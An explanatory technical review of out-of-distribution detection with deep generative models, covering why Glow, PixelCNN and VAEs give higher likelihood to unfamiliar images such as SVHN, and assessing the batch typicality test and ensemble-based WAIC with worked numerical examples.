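# Typicality tests and WAIC as out-of-distribution scores for deep generative models

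## Using a model's likelihood to detect unfamiliar images

A deep generative model is a neural network that learns the probability distribution behind a collection of data, such as photographs, from examples. Many such models can produce new images, and many can also compute how probable an existing image is under the learned distribution. This probability could be used to screen the inputs to a classifier. A classifier trained on ten kinds of object will assign any picture to one of the ten, often with high confidence. A generative model trained on the same images could serve as a safety filter that rejects pictures unlike them before they reach the classifier. Researchers call this task out-of-distribution detection. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from another.

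Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, reported that deep generative models can assign higher probability density to kinds of images they were not trained on than to their own training images. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, independently found the same thing and proposed a remedy, the Watanabe-Akaike Information Criterion (WAIC), computed from an ensemble of generative models. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed a second remedy, a typicality test for batches of images. Later evidence on how well either remedy works on single images is mostly unfavorable.

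### The task and the density rule

Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2019) define the task formally in *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The detector has a training set of more than 25,000 inputs, each with more than 500 dimensions, drawn independently from a distribution p\*. It must decide whether a single new input came from p\* or from some other distribution, of which it has no examples.

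Judging a single input matches how people use these systems, though it seems nearly impossible. Choi and colleagues consider a model that serves predictions over the internet to anonymous users, each of whom may send only one request. An alternative is to train a classifier on anomalies collected in advance, but this is unrealistic when the anomalies are rare, such as medical seizures, or designed by an adversary.

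The standard approach goes back to *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (Bishop, 1994), which treated novel input as an important source of error in neural networks and tested a numerical measure of novelty on the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines. The version that later work adopted fits a density p(x|θ), where θ stands for the model's parameters, to the training data and flags a new input x as out-of-distribution (OOD) if p(x|θ) is below a chosen threshold τ.

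In practice everyone works with the log-likelihood, the logarithm of that density in nats (units of the natural logarithm). Three families of model supply one:

- A normalizing flow is an invertible network f that turns an image x into a latent vector z of the same size, for which the density is known, usually a standard Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula then gives the exact value: log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|. The second term, the volume term, corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes space around x.
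- A variational autoencoder (VAE) assumes that a short hidden vector z generated each image. Its likelihood is an integral over all possible z, which nobody can compute exactly. Training therefore maximizes a lower bound, and at test time one estimates the integral by sampling values of z that an encoder network proposes for the image in question.
- An autoregressive model, such as PixelCNN, predicts each pixel value from the ones before it, and adds up the log-probabilities.

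Generative adversarial networks, which also produce images, drop out because their likelihood is hard even to approximate.

### The failure of 2018

Most of the evidence comes from four small datasets. MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (thumbnails of clothing) contain grayscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 values each. CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles in ten classes) and SVHN (house numbers from Google Street View) contain color images of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 values each. Telling the two datasets in each pair apart looks like an easy test, because they share a format but no person would confuse their contents.

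Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on Fashion-MNIST and on CIFAR-10. They made the network smaller so that it would fit on one graphics processor, and it performed almost as well as the original, reaching 3.46 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 compared with 3.35. Bits per dimension is the negative log-likelihood in base 2 divided by the number of pixel values, so lower numbers mean higher likelihood. They then ran each model on held-out images from its own dataset and on images from a different dataset with the same image format.

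| Glow trained on | Tested on | Average bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST, training images | 2.902 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST, test images | 2.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST, test images | 1.833 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN, test images | 2.389 |

On average, both models give the foreign images a higher likelihood than their own training images. The gap is only about one bit per dimension, but over 3,072 dimensions it adds up to roughly 2,290 nats in favor of house numbers. A Glow trained on SVHN reaches 2.057 bits per dimension on SVHN, and the CIFAR-10 model, which was trained without any house numbers, comes within a third of a bit per dimension of that.

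Histograms showed the whole SVHN distribution shifted toward higher likelihood, so a few outliers did not cause the higher average. The gap was present throughout training, so early stopping would not remove it. A PixelCNN and a VAE behaved the same way on both dataset pairs. The gap also appeared with training sets other than CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. A Glow trained on CelebA (photographs of celebrities) assigned higher likelihood to SVHN than to CelebA, and one trained on ImageNet assigned much higher likelihood to SVHN, and slightly higher likelihood to CIFAR-10, than to ImageNet.

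One suspected cause of SVHN's higher likelihoods was the volume term. In the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the latent term gave SVHN slightly lower values than CIFAR-10, as one would hope, but the volume term raised SVHN's total likelihood above CIFAR-10's. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore trained a variant whose volume term is the same for every image, and it still assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN.

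For that variant they could say something about why. Expand the log-likelihood to second order around a point x₀, and suppose that both datasets have x₀ as their mean, which is roughly true of CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The average log-likelihood of the foreign dataset q, minus that of the training distribution p\*, is then approximately

½ Tr[ ∇² log p(x₀) · (Σ_q − Σ_p\*) ]

where Σ_q and Σ_p\* are the covariance matrices of the two datasets and ∇² log p(x₀) is the curvature of the log-density at the mean. If the log-density curves downward there, a dataset with less variance gets a higher likelihood. SVHN has less variance than CIFAR-10 in all three color channels (49.6 against 61.9, 52.7 against 59.2 and 53.6 against 68.1, summed over pixel positions). In the constant-volume flow with a Gaussian latent density, the expression reduces to a sum of these three differences with weights that cannot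 be negative, whatever the network has learned. In the paper's phrase, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10.

The same reasoning predicts that fading any image toward mid-gray should raise its likelihood, and it did for both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. A uniformly gray image scored 0.589 bits per dimension under the ordinary CIFAR-10 Glow, a much higher likelihood than the average for any dataset in the table, while random pixels scored 15.773. Low likelihood therefore detects noise but misses smooth, low-contrast images. The derivation is a crude local approximation, as the paper acknowledges, and its guarantee about the sign applies only to the constant-volume flow, not to ordinary Glow.

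### Measuring a detector: AUROC and FPR80

Averages over a dataset don't show how often a detector would go wrong on single images, so most papers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability, given here as a percentage, that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a more anomalous score than a randomly chosen ID input.

Suppose three ID images have log-likelihoods of −7,000, −6,400 and −5,800, and three OOD images have −6,600, −5,500 and −5,000. Under Bishop's rule, a lower likelihood means a more anomalous image. The OOD image has the lower likelihood in only two of the nine possible OOD–ID pairs (−6,600 is below −6,400 and −5,800), so the AUROC is 2/9, or about 22%. A perfect detector gets 100% and guessing gets 50%. An AUROC well below 50% means that the likelihood does help distinguish OOD images from ID images, but that OOD images tend to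 have the higher values.

Choi and colleagues measured an AUROC of 7.5% for a single Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN. This means a random SVHN house number has a higher likelihood than a random CIFAR-10 image more than nine times in ten. Their VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST scored 42.3% against MNIST, where the likelihoods mostly overlap. Both models scored 100% against random noise.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a detector in use needs a single threshold. FPR80 is the false-positive rate at the threshold that gives an 80% true-positive rate. If OOD inputs count as the positives, FPR80 is the percentage of ID images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 80% of OOD inputs. Lower is better, and random guessing gives 80%.

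### Why each pair runs in both directions

If likelihood gets an AUROC below 50, flagging high likelihoods instead of low ones raises it above 50 for that pair of datasets but can ruin detection for another. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) reports results for continuous normalizing flows, a newer kind of flow that transforms an image gradually by integrating a learned differential equation. Likelihood got an AUROC of 10.5 for CIFAR-10→SVHN (trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as OOD) and 98.0 for SVHN→CIFAR-10. Flagging high likelihoods instead would change these to 89.5 and 2.0. Choosing the right direction therefore requires knowing what the OOD images will look like.

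Nalisnick and colleagues had already found this asymmetry in 2018. A Glow trained on SVHN correctly gives CIFAR-10 the lower likelihood, and the same holds when training on MNIST and testing on Fashion-MNIST. A score that is merely biased toward flagging busier images can therefore look excellent if the model is trained on the plainer dataset. Glazunov and Zarras (2022), in *Do Bayesian Variational Autoencoders Know What They Don't Know?*, give this as their reason for testing every pair of datasets in both directions. In one of their set-ups, which averaged over 200 versions of a VAE, likelihood got an AUROC of 99.98 and an FPR80 of 0.00 when the model was trained on MNIST and tested on Fashion-MNIST. In the opposite direction, the figures were 40.4 and 95.2, a failure that the first experiment alone would not have revealed.

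Which direction is harder also depends somewhat on the model. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato found that the likelihood of a VAE trained on SVHN did poorly at detecting CIFAR-10 images, while the reverse worked decently, the opposite of the 2018 pattern. In the 2019 typicality paper, Nalisnick and colleagues report that a Glow trained on CelebA gives CIFAR-10 almost exactly the same distribution of likelihoods as CelebA, while a PixelCNN and a VAE show less overlap. So a result for one pair of datasets under one model is weak evidence about the same pair under another model.

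### Ensembles, and two things to read off them

Ordinary training produces a single setting of the weights, one that approximately maximizes the likelihood of the training data. Because the model has far more weights than there are training images, many other settings would fit the data about as well. Uncertainty about which setting is right is called epistemic uncertainty. Bayesian methods represent it with a posterior distribution p(θ|D), which measures how plausible each setting θ is given the training data D.

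Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a large network, so researchers use a finite ensemble of models fitted to the same data. One way to build an ensemble is to train several networks separately from different random starting weights; Choi and colleagues used five. Another is to sample weights from an approximate posterior, as Glazunov and Zarras did for the decoder, the half of a VAE that turns hidden vectors into images. In both cases, researchers hope the models will assign similar likelihoods to images like the training data, because they were all fitted to it, and widely varying likelihoods to images unlike it.

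An ensemble produces several log-likelihoods for each image, which can be used to score the image by their level or their spread. Level is how high the log-likelihoods are, and scores of this kind include a single model's log-likelihood and the ensemble's mean log-likelihood. Spread is how far apart the log-likelihoods are. Suppose three models give a CIFAR-10 test image log-likelihoods of −6,498, −6,500 and −6,502 nats, and give an image of a house number −4,700, −5,000 and −5,300. The house number looks more familiar by level, because its mean is 1,500 nats higher, but far less familiar by spread, because its standard deviation is 300 nats rather than 2.

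Averaging likelihoods across models does not by itself stop unfamiliar images from scoring too high. Nalisnick and colleagues averaged the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models and got nearly the same histograms as from one. SVHN images still scored higher than the CIFAR-10 training images, as expected if all five models make the same mistake. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato concluded that a detector should set its threshold on how much the likelihood varies between models, not on the likelihood itself.

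Whether typicality and WAIC do worse than "simple likelihood scores" therefore depends on which scores are meant. In Glazunov and Zarras's experiments on VAEs, measures of spread beat both typicality and WAIC in most cases, often by a wide margin, while the mean log-likelihood beat them in some cases and lost in others. Spread is not reliable everywhere, though. In the continuous flows of Bomatter and colleagues, the variance across five models overlapped heavily between ID and OOD images, so it was of little use for detection.

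## The 2019 typicality test for batches of images

A Glow trained on CIFAR-10 gives images of house numbers a higher density than its own training images, yet nobody has seen it generate a house number. Similarly, an all-black image had the highest density of any input the researchers tried on the Fashion-MNIST model, but the model never generated one. In 2019 Nalisnick and colleagues conjectured that this happens because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, a model's samples need not fall where its density is highest. If so, a detector should test whether an input lies where samples fall, and flag unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones.

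The most probable outcome can be one that almost never happens. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. In 100 tosses, the most probable sequence is 100 heads, which has a probability of about 1 in 38,000. Any particular sequence of 90 heads and 10 tails is 3.5 billion times less probable, but there are about 17 trillion such sequences, and together they make up 13% of the total probability. A run of 100 heads would be good reason to doubt the 90% figure, even though no other sequence is more probable.

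### The typical set

Information theory makes this precise through the entropy of a distribution p, written H[p], which is the average negative log-likelihood of p's own samples. Take a sequence of M independent inputs x₁, …, x_M and a small tolerance ε. The sequence belongs to the typical set of p if

| −(1/M) Σ log p(x_m) − H[p] | ≤ ε

A sequence of M inputs is in the typical set if its average negative log-likelihood is within ε of the entropy H[p]. When the inputs come from p, each one's negative log-likelihood has expected value H[p], so by the law of large numbers the average approaches H[p] as M grows. This result, the asymptotic equipartition property, implies that for any ε > 0, a long enough sequence from p is in the typical set with probability above 1 − ε.

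The guarantee covers only sequences drawn from p. Sequences from other distributions may also fall in the typical set, and most of the test's failures happen when they do.

### A Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions

The standard example is a Gaussian with mean zero and unit variance in each of d dimensions. Its log-density at x is −(d/2) log 2π − ‖x‖²/2, and its entropy is (d/2)(1 + log 2π). For a single vector, the condition above therefore reduces to

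½ | d − ‖x‖² | ≤ ε

A vector at distance √d from the origin satisfies this condition for every ε. With d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, that distance is about 55.4. The log density at the origin is 3,072/2 = 1,536 nats higher than at that distance.

Samples stay close to the radius because ‖x‖² is a sum of 3,072 independent squares, each with mean 1 and variance 2. The log-density of a sample therefore has a standard deviation of √(3,072/2), or about 39 nats. The log-density at the origin is about 39 standard deviations above the average for samples. Nearly all samples have a radius between 53 and 58, so they form a thin shell around the origin.

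Almost no samples fall near the middle because it has so little volume. Halving the radius from 55.4 to 27.7 raises the log-density by 1,152 nats, but the volume available at a given radius grows as the radius to the power 3,071, so the log-volume falls by about 2,129 nats. Together, these changes make a sample less likely to fall at the smaller radius by a factor of about e⁹⁷⁷. If the origin stands for a uniformly gray image, this Gaussian assigns that image the highest density but almost never generates anything like it.

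The theorem is about long sequences. A single Gaussian vector qualifies only because its log-density is a sum of 3,072 independent terms, as Nalisnick and colleagues point out in a footnote. Neighboring pixels in a photograph depend heavily on one another, so for images the theorem clearly applies only when the sequence is a large batch of independent images.

### How the test works

Nobody can write down the typical set of a neural network the way one can for a Gaussian, so the test checks the defining inequality numerically:

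1. Average the negative log-likelihood over the training images, and use the result as an estimate of the model's entropy.
2. Draw K batches of M images, with replacement, from in-distribution images held out of training. For each batch, compute the typicality score: the absolute difference between the batch's average log-likelihood and the training average.
3. Take the 99th percentile of these K scores as the threshold.
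4. When a new batch of M images arrives, compute its typicality score and reject the whole batch as OOD if the score exceeds the threshold.

Step 2 is a bootstrap, which resamples the available data to estimate how much a statistic varies. The first three steps happen before deployment, though each batch size needs its own threshold. At test time, the only significant computation is evaluating the M likelihoods. The procedure works with any model whose likelihood one can compute or approximate well.

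Larger batches help because averages vary less than single values. Suppose the log-likelihoods of familiar images have a standard deviation of 1,000 nats and an unfamiliar dataset averages 2,000 nats higher. At the 99% level, the threshold is roughly 2,576 nats for one image, 1,820 for two and 815 for ten. Most unfamiliar images would pass the test on their own, but a batch of ten would almost never pass. Results at M = 10 are therefore weak evidence of how the score performs on single images, to which later researchers applied it.

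The test uses held-out images because a model fits its training images somewhat better than new ones. In the 2018 Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the difference between training and test images was 0.078 bits per dimension, or about 166 nats per image. Without held-out data, the test would flag large batches of ordinary test images. With held-out data, however, the threshold shrinks toward this 166-nat difference rather than toward zero as M grows, so the test misses an unfamiliar dataset at every batch size if the dataset's average lies within 166 nats of the training average. House numbers are far outside this range, at about 2,120 nats from the training average.

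### Why the training data gave a better entropy estimate

Step 1 departs from the theory by estimating the entropy from training data. The definition averages over the model's own samples, so one could instead generate many images and average their negative log-likelihoods. Nalisnick and colleagues tried this and got worse detection in almost every setting. With the Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST, the test rejected no batches of NotMNIST (letters in many typefaces) at M = 10 or M = 25 when it used generated samples, but 69% and 100% when it used training data. With a Glow trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, switching from training data to generated samples lowered the rejection rate for SVHN at M = 2 from 78% to 29%. Generated samples did better only on MNIST at M = 2.

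The paper attributes most of the difference to the likelihoods of generated samples being more spread out. A shifted center would also weaken the test. A perfect model's samples would have the same average likelihood as its training images, but these models are far from perfect. Suppose the training images average 6,000 nats of negative log-likelihood and the generated samples, which set the center, average 6,500. The threshold must then be at least 500 nats for familiar batches to pass, so anything between 6,000 and 7,000 nats passes, including images 1,000 nats less likely than the training data. A shift of this kind would explain the missed NotMNIST batches, since Glow gives NotMNIST lower likelihoods than Fashion-MNIST.

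When the training average replaces the entropy, the test checks whether a batch has about the same average likelihood as the training data, not whether it belongs to the model's typical set. The two checks are equivalent only if the model has learned the data distribution exactly.

### Results on Glow, PixelCNN and a VAE

The experiments used a Glow, a PixelCNN and a VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST, and three more Glow models trained on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each model, Nalisnick and colleagues used 5,000 images from the test split to set the threshold with K = 50 resampled batches, then divided another 5,000 into batches of size M and classified each batch. They repeated this 10 times with different random splits but the same trained models, so the repeats don't measure how much the results would change after retraining. With only 50 resamples, the 99th percentile depends on the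 largest one or two scores, although the researchers found that a larger K made little difference.

The table gives the average percentage of batches rejected. False alarms are rejected batches of the kind of image the model was trained on, and their percentage is averaged over the three batch sizes.

| Model and training data | OOD images | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
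| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 0–2 |
| Glow, SVHN | ImageNet | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0–2 |
| Glow, ImageNet | SVHN | 78 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 20 | 74 | 1 |
| Glow, Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 14 | 100 | 100 | 1–2 |
| Glow, Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST | 8 | 69 | 100 | 1–2 |
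| PixelCNN, Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 56 | 100 | 100 | 3–5 |
| PixelCNN, Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3–5 |
| VAE, Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 37 | 94 | 96 | 3–4 |
| VAE, Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST | 99 | 100 | 100 | 3–4 |

On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the pair of datasets that started the discussion, the test detects every SVHN batch of ten images and falsely flags about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. With batches of two, 58% of the SVHN batches pass as familiar. The test treats a batch as familiar unless there is enough evidence against it, which Nalisnick and colleagues concede is the wrong default for safety-critical uses. Reversing that default would require examples of unfamiliar data.

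Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2020) independently reran the test as the baseline for their own batch detector in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Detection with Divergence Guarantee in Deep Generative Models*, and found the same pattern. On the original team's Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test reached an AUROC of 98.6 against SVHN with batches of five and 99.9 with batches of ten. On a Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST, it reached 97.6 and 99.7 against MNIST, but only 77.5 and 87.1 against NotMNIST.

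### Other tests on the same batches

A comparison with Student's t-test, the textbook check for a difference between two averages, suggests that little of this success is due to typical sets. Applied to the log-likelihoods of a batch and of the training data, the t-test rejected 44% of SVHN batches at M = 2 for the CIFAR-10 Glow, against 42% for the typicality test. For the ImageNet Glow at M = 25, it rejected 72% of CIFAR-10 batches, against 74% for the typicality test. The typicality test had a clear lead in a few cases with very small batches, such as 56% against 23% for PixelCNN and MNIST at M = 2, and Nalisnick and colleagues credit the bootstrap threshold for such gains. The method is therefore, in practice, a well-calibrated comparison of average likelihoods.

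The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares whole distributions of log-likelihoods, so in principle it can detect a dataset whose log-likelihoods have the expected average but a different spread. It rejected nothing at M = 2, because two values are too few to reach the 99% level. At M = 25, it did best of the tests on the hardest natural-image pair in the table, rejecting 89% of CIFAR-10 batches under the Glow model trained on ImageNet.

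Two more computationally demanding tests, maximum mean discrepancy and kernelized Stein discrepancy, compared images using the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to each pixel, which carries far more information than a single number. On NotMNIST under PixelCNN, where every likelihood test failed, they rejected 100% and 61% of batches, respectively, at M = 10. On MNIST under the same model, however, they rejected only 27% and 29%, while the typicality test rejected 100%. They were also too slow for the color images. The comparison omits WAIC because the researchers could not reproduce its published results.

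The last competing method uses the Gaussian shell most directly, by measuring how far an image's latent vector under Glow lies from the shell. Choi and colleagues had tried this on single images with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The distance to the shell's theoretical radius of 55.4 gave an AUROC of 74.4 for SVHN, far better than the likelihood's 7.5. But it gave only 22.9 for CelebA and 12.3 for ImageNet images at the same resolution, where the likelihood reached 75.6 and 93.8. These low AUROCs mean that CelebA and ImageNet images usually landed nearer to the theoretical radius than CIFAR-10 images did. The method failed partly because Glow does not put its training data on the theoretical shell. It mapped CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA to shells with average radii between 42 and 54.

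Nalisnick and colleagues reran a version of this distance test on batches, setting the threshold by bootstrap as in their typicality test. With the CIFAR-10 Glow, it rejected 9%, 19% and 35% of SVHN batches at M = 2, 10 and 25. With the Fashion-MNIST Glow, it rejected no MNIST batches at any of these sizes, but it rejected 96% of NotMNIST batches at M = 2, compared with 8% for the typicality test. It also rejected more ImageNet batches than the typicality test with the CIFAR-10 Glow, 87% compared with 64% at M = 2. The distance test ignores the volume term, which raised SVHN's likelihoods above CIFAR-10's in the 2018 results, so it misses most of the difference between the two datasets. Nalisnick and colleagues offer a similar explanation, and add that a flow with a Gaussian latent density does not necessarily produce Gaussian latent vectors.

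### Where the test fails

The PixelCNN trained on Fashion-MNIST gives NotMNIST almost the same distribution of likelihoods as Fashion-MNIST. At M = 25, the test rejected 1% of NotMNIST batches, compared with 5% of Fashion-MNIST batches. The test easily detected NotMNIST with the VAE and, in larger batches, with Glow.

The test does even worse with Glow trained on CelebA. The average likelihoods of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were closer to the CelebA training average than the CelebA test average was, so no threshold can reject the CIFAR images without also rejecting the CelebA test images. In the rerun by Zhang and colleagues, the AUROC for CelebA against CIFAR-10 was 7.2 with batches of five and 1.7 with batches of ten. It fell with larger batches because averaging makes any difference between the datasets clearer, and here CIFAR-10 looked more typical than the CelebA test images. Zhang and colleagues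 warn that these figures may be unfair to the test, since they could not get their Glow to assign matching likelihoods to the training and test halves of CelebA. With matching halves, the AUROC should not drop much below 50, which is still no better than guessing.

The test's third failure is on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches even at M = 150. Nalisnick and colleagues call this unsurprising because, they say, CIFAR-10 is a subset of CIFAR-100, which violates the condition under which they had shown the test to work. They are wrong about both the subset claim and the condition.

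### The consistency condition and its proof

A test is consistent if it detects any departure from p once the batch is large enough. The paper claims that the typicality test is consistent against a distribution q unless q's typical set lies inside p's. It adds that a model with higher entropy has a larger typical set, which is therefore more likely to contain that of another distribution.

As M grows, the typicality score converges to the difference between E_q[−log p(x)], the average negative log-likelihood that p gives to samples from q, and H[p]. The proof is by contradiction and starts from the assumption that this difference is zero. The average is then within ε of H[p], and the proof's conclusion from this is that the typical set of q lies inside that of p.

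That last step does not follow. Whether a sequence is in q's typical set depends on its likelihood under q, and whether it is in p's depends on its likelihood under p. Equal averages ensure that most long sequences drawn from q land in p's typical set, but not that every member of q's typical set does.

For a one-dimensional counterexample, let p be the standard Gaussian and q the uniform distribution between −√3 and √3, which has the same mean and variance. Since −log p(x) = ½ log 2π + x²/2, its average depends only on the average of x², which is 1 under both distributions. The average under q is therefore 1.419 nats, the entropy of p, so the typicality score converges to zero as the batch grows. The density of q is constant on its interval, so every sequence within that interval, including a sequence of M zeros, belongs to q's typical set. Under p, the zeros average 0.919 nats, half a nat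 below the entropy, so for any ε below 0.5 the sequence lies outside p's typical set. The typical set of q is therefore not inside that of p at any batch size, and the paper's proposition wrongly implies that the test will detect q.

An equal average log-likelihood does not imply that one typical set contains the other. With large batches, the test can detect q only if q's average log-likelihood under the model differs from that of the training data by more than the held-out images' average does. In every failure above, q does not meet this condition, or the difference is too small for the batch sizes tried. Zhang and colleagues produced such a case on purpose by doubling the contrast of SVHN images, which lowered their likelihoods until the distribution of those likelihoods coincided with CIFAR-10's.

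This also explains the CIFAR-100 result better. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists the classes of both datasets, and none of the ten in CIFAR-10 is among the hundred in CIFAR-100. For example, CIFAR-100 has a class for pickup trucks, which CIFAR-10 deliberately excludes from both its automobile and truck classes. Even if CIFAR-10 were a subset of CIFAR-100, the paper's exception would not apply, because it requires the typical set of the unfamiliar data to lie inside the model's. But both datasets come from the same collection of 80 million tiny web images, so it is not very surprising that a model fitted to one gives the other nearly the same likelihoods.

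A later theorem has the same dependence on averages. Laine and Tomlin (2020), in *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions*, bound the probability that the test misses a batch of n samples from a distribution q, taking the worst case over all q that differ from p by at least a given amount. For n large enough, the bound is the largest value of

exp{ −n ( D_KL(q‖p) + H[q] − H[p] − 3ε ) } + 3ε

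where D_KL(q‖p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q is from p. The divergence plus the entropy of q equals E_q[−log p(x)], so the bracket is just the difference in average negative log-likelihood, minus 3ε. If the averages are equal, the bound exceeds 1 and says nothing, and the uniform distribution in the counterexample is one of the cases it has to cover. It is also empty when the unfamiliar data have the higher likelihood, as house numbers do, even though the test handles them well.

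One response is to compare more than one average. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, still use the batch typicality test as a baseline, but object that a single likelihood discards most of what a model has learned. Their models are probabilistic circuits, networks in which every internal node represents a distribution over some of the variables. They compute a likelihood at many nodes and compare the average at each one. This detected shifts better than the typicality test on tabular data and MNIST. They acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish two distributions that agree on all of these averages.

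### Imperfect models and mixed batches

A typicality test compares inputs with the model's distribution, which can differ from the distribution of the data. Laine and Tomlin measured this difference on synthetic data from a mixture of 20 well-separated Gaussians in 100 dimensions. They fitted five models of the same form as the true distribution, each from a different random start. Each model used only about 12 of its 20 components and stretched some of them across the empty space between clusters. Nearly all the real data fell inside each model's typical set, but only about 40% of a model's own samples fell inside the true distribution's typical set. A typicality test with such a model would therefore accept points from the empty regions. Maximum-likelihood training allows this because it rewards density at the training points and does not directly penalize density elsewhere. Laine and Tomlin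 propose training several models and flagging data that are atypical for any of them.

The batch requirement limits where the test can be used. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) argues that in most applications inputs do not arrive in batches that are either all familiar or all unfamiliar. By the 2018 averages, ten CIFAR-10 test images under Glow have an expected log-likelihood about 166 nats per image below the training average. Replacing one of them with a house-number image raises the expected average to about 63 nats above it, so the mixed batch would, on average, look more typical than the clean one.

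## WAIC from an ensemble of generative models

WAIC, the other early remedy, scores one image at a time, unlike the typicality test, which needs a batch, but it requires several models trained on the same data. Choi and colleagues took its formula from Bayesian statistics, where statisticians use it instead to estimate how well a fitted model will predict new data from the same source as the training data.

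### What Watanabe's criterion estimates

A model's likelihood on its own training data overstates how well it will predict new data. Leave-one-out cross-validation avoids this by refitting the model without one observation and recording the log-density that the refitted model gives to that observation. Repeating this for all n observations requires n refits.

WAIC needs only one fit. Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari (2013), in *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models*, write it as

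Σᵢ log E_θ[p(yᵢ|θ)] − Σᵢ Var_θ[log p(yᵢ|θ)]

where y₁, …, yₙ are the training observations, and E_θ and Var_θ are the mean and variance over the posterior distribution of the parameters. The first sum is the flattering score on the training data, and the second sum corrects it.

WAIC subtracts a variance to correct for scoring an observation that was also used in training. Suppose the log-likelihood of one training observation has mean m and variance v over the posterior. If v is small, the log of the average likelihood is about m + v/2. Removing the observation from the training data divides the posterior weight of each setting θ by the likelihood that θ gives to that observation. Under the reweighted posterior, the log of the average likelihood is about m − v/2. Including the observation in the training data therefore raised its score by about v, which is the amount WAIC subtracts.

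In the simplest case, Gelman and colleagues fit the mean of n normally distributed observations with known variance. The n variance terms in WAIC add up to about 1, the number of parameters, so the average correction per observation is only about 1/n.

Watanabe (2010) shows in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* that WAIC, averaged over possible training sets, equals the expected loss on new data up to an error that shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. WAIC also agrees with leave-one-out cross-validation as n grows. The theory covers models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings produce the same distribution, so using neural networks does not by itself rule out WAIC.

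Watanabe tested the theory on a network with three hidden units, using 100 training sets of 200 observations each and 2,000 posterior samples per set. The average error on new data, measured relative to the best setting of the network, was 0.0264. The average WAIC estimate was 0.0278, while the uncorrected training error was −0.0511. But WAIC and the actual error agreed only on average. Their correlation across training sets was −0.873, so the sets with higher estimates tended to have lower errors, as Watanabe's theory predicts. Gelman and colleagues also caution that such corrections are at best right on average.

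Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, use WAIC for its intended purpose of comparing models. They fitted several networks to noisy samples from part of a curve's range and tested them on the rest. Networks with better WAIC scores, computed from the training data alone, tended to have smaller errors outside the training range. Each network received a single score, which did not show which inputs were unfamiliar.

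### From a total over the training data to a score for one image

Choi and colleagues apply the formula to a single test image x:

WAIC(x) = E_θ[log p(x|θ)] − Var_θ[log p(x|θ)]

"WAIC, but Why? Generative Ensembles for Robust Anomaly Detection" treats a low WAIC as a sign that an image is OOD. It uses five separately trained networks in place of samples from the posterior.

The first term is now the mean of the log-likelihoods instead of the log of the mean likelihood. Watanabe's *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (2007) provides a precedent. It defines one criterion for predictions averaged over the posterior and another for Gibbs estimation, which predicts from a single random posterior sample. The formula of Choi and colleagues corresponds to the Gibbs criterion with the sign reversed, except that its correction is a variance, while the 2007 paper uses twice the gap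 between the log of the average likelihood and the average log-likelihood. By the calculation above, this gap is about v/2 when v is small, which makes the two corrections nearly the same.

The two corrections are interchangeable in Watanabe's setting, but they can be very different for large networks and unfamiliar images. Suppose again that three models give a CIFAR-10 image log-likelihoods of −6,498, −6,500 and −6,502, and a house number −4,700, −5,000 and −5,300. With the variance as the correction, the CIFAR-10 image scores −6,504 and the house number −95,000, so the detector flags the house number. With the 2007 correction, the scores are about −6,502 and −5,598, so the detector treats the house number as more familiar than the CIFAR-10 image.

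The guarantee does not carry over to the new use for several reasons, the most basic being that a test image was never in the training data. The correction removes the advantage that a training observation gets from having influenced the posterior, and a new image has no such advantage. The average likelihood over the posterior is already the model's prediction for the new image, with no bias to correct. Subtracting the variance may still be a sensible penalty for disagreement between models.

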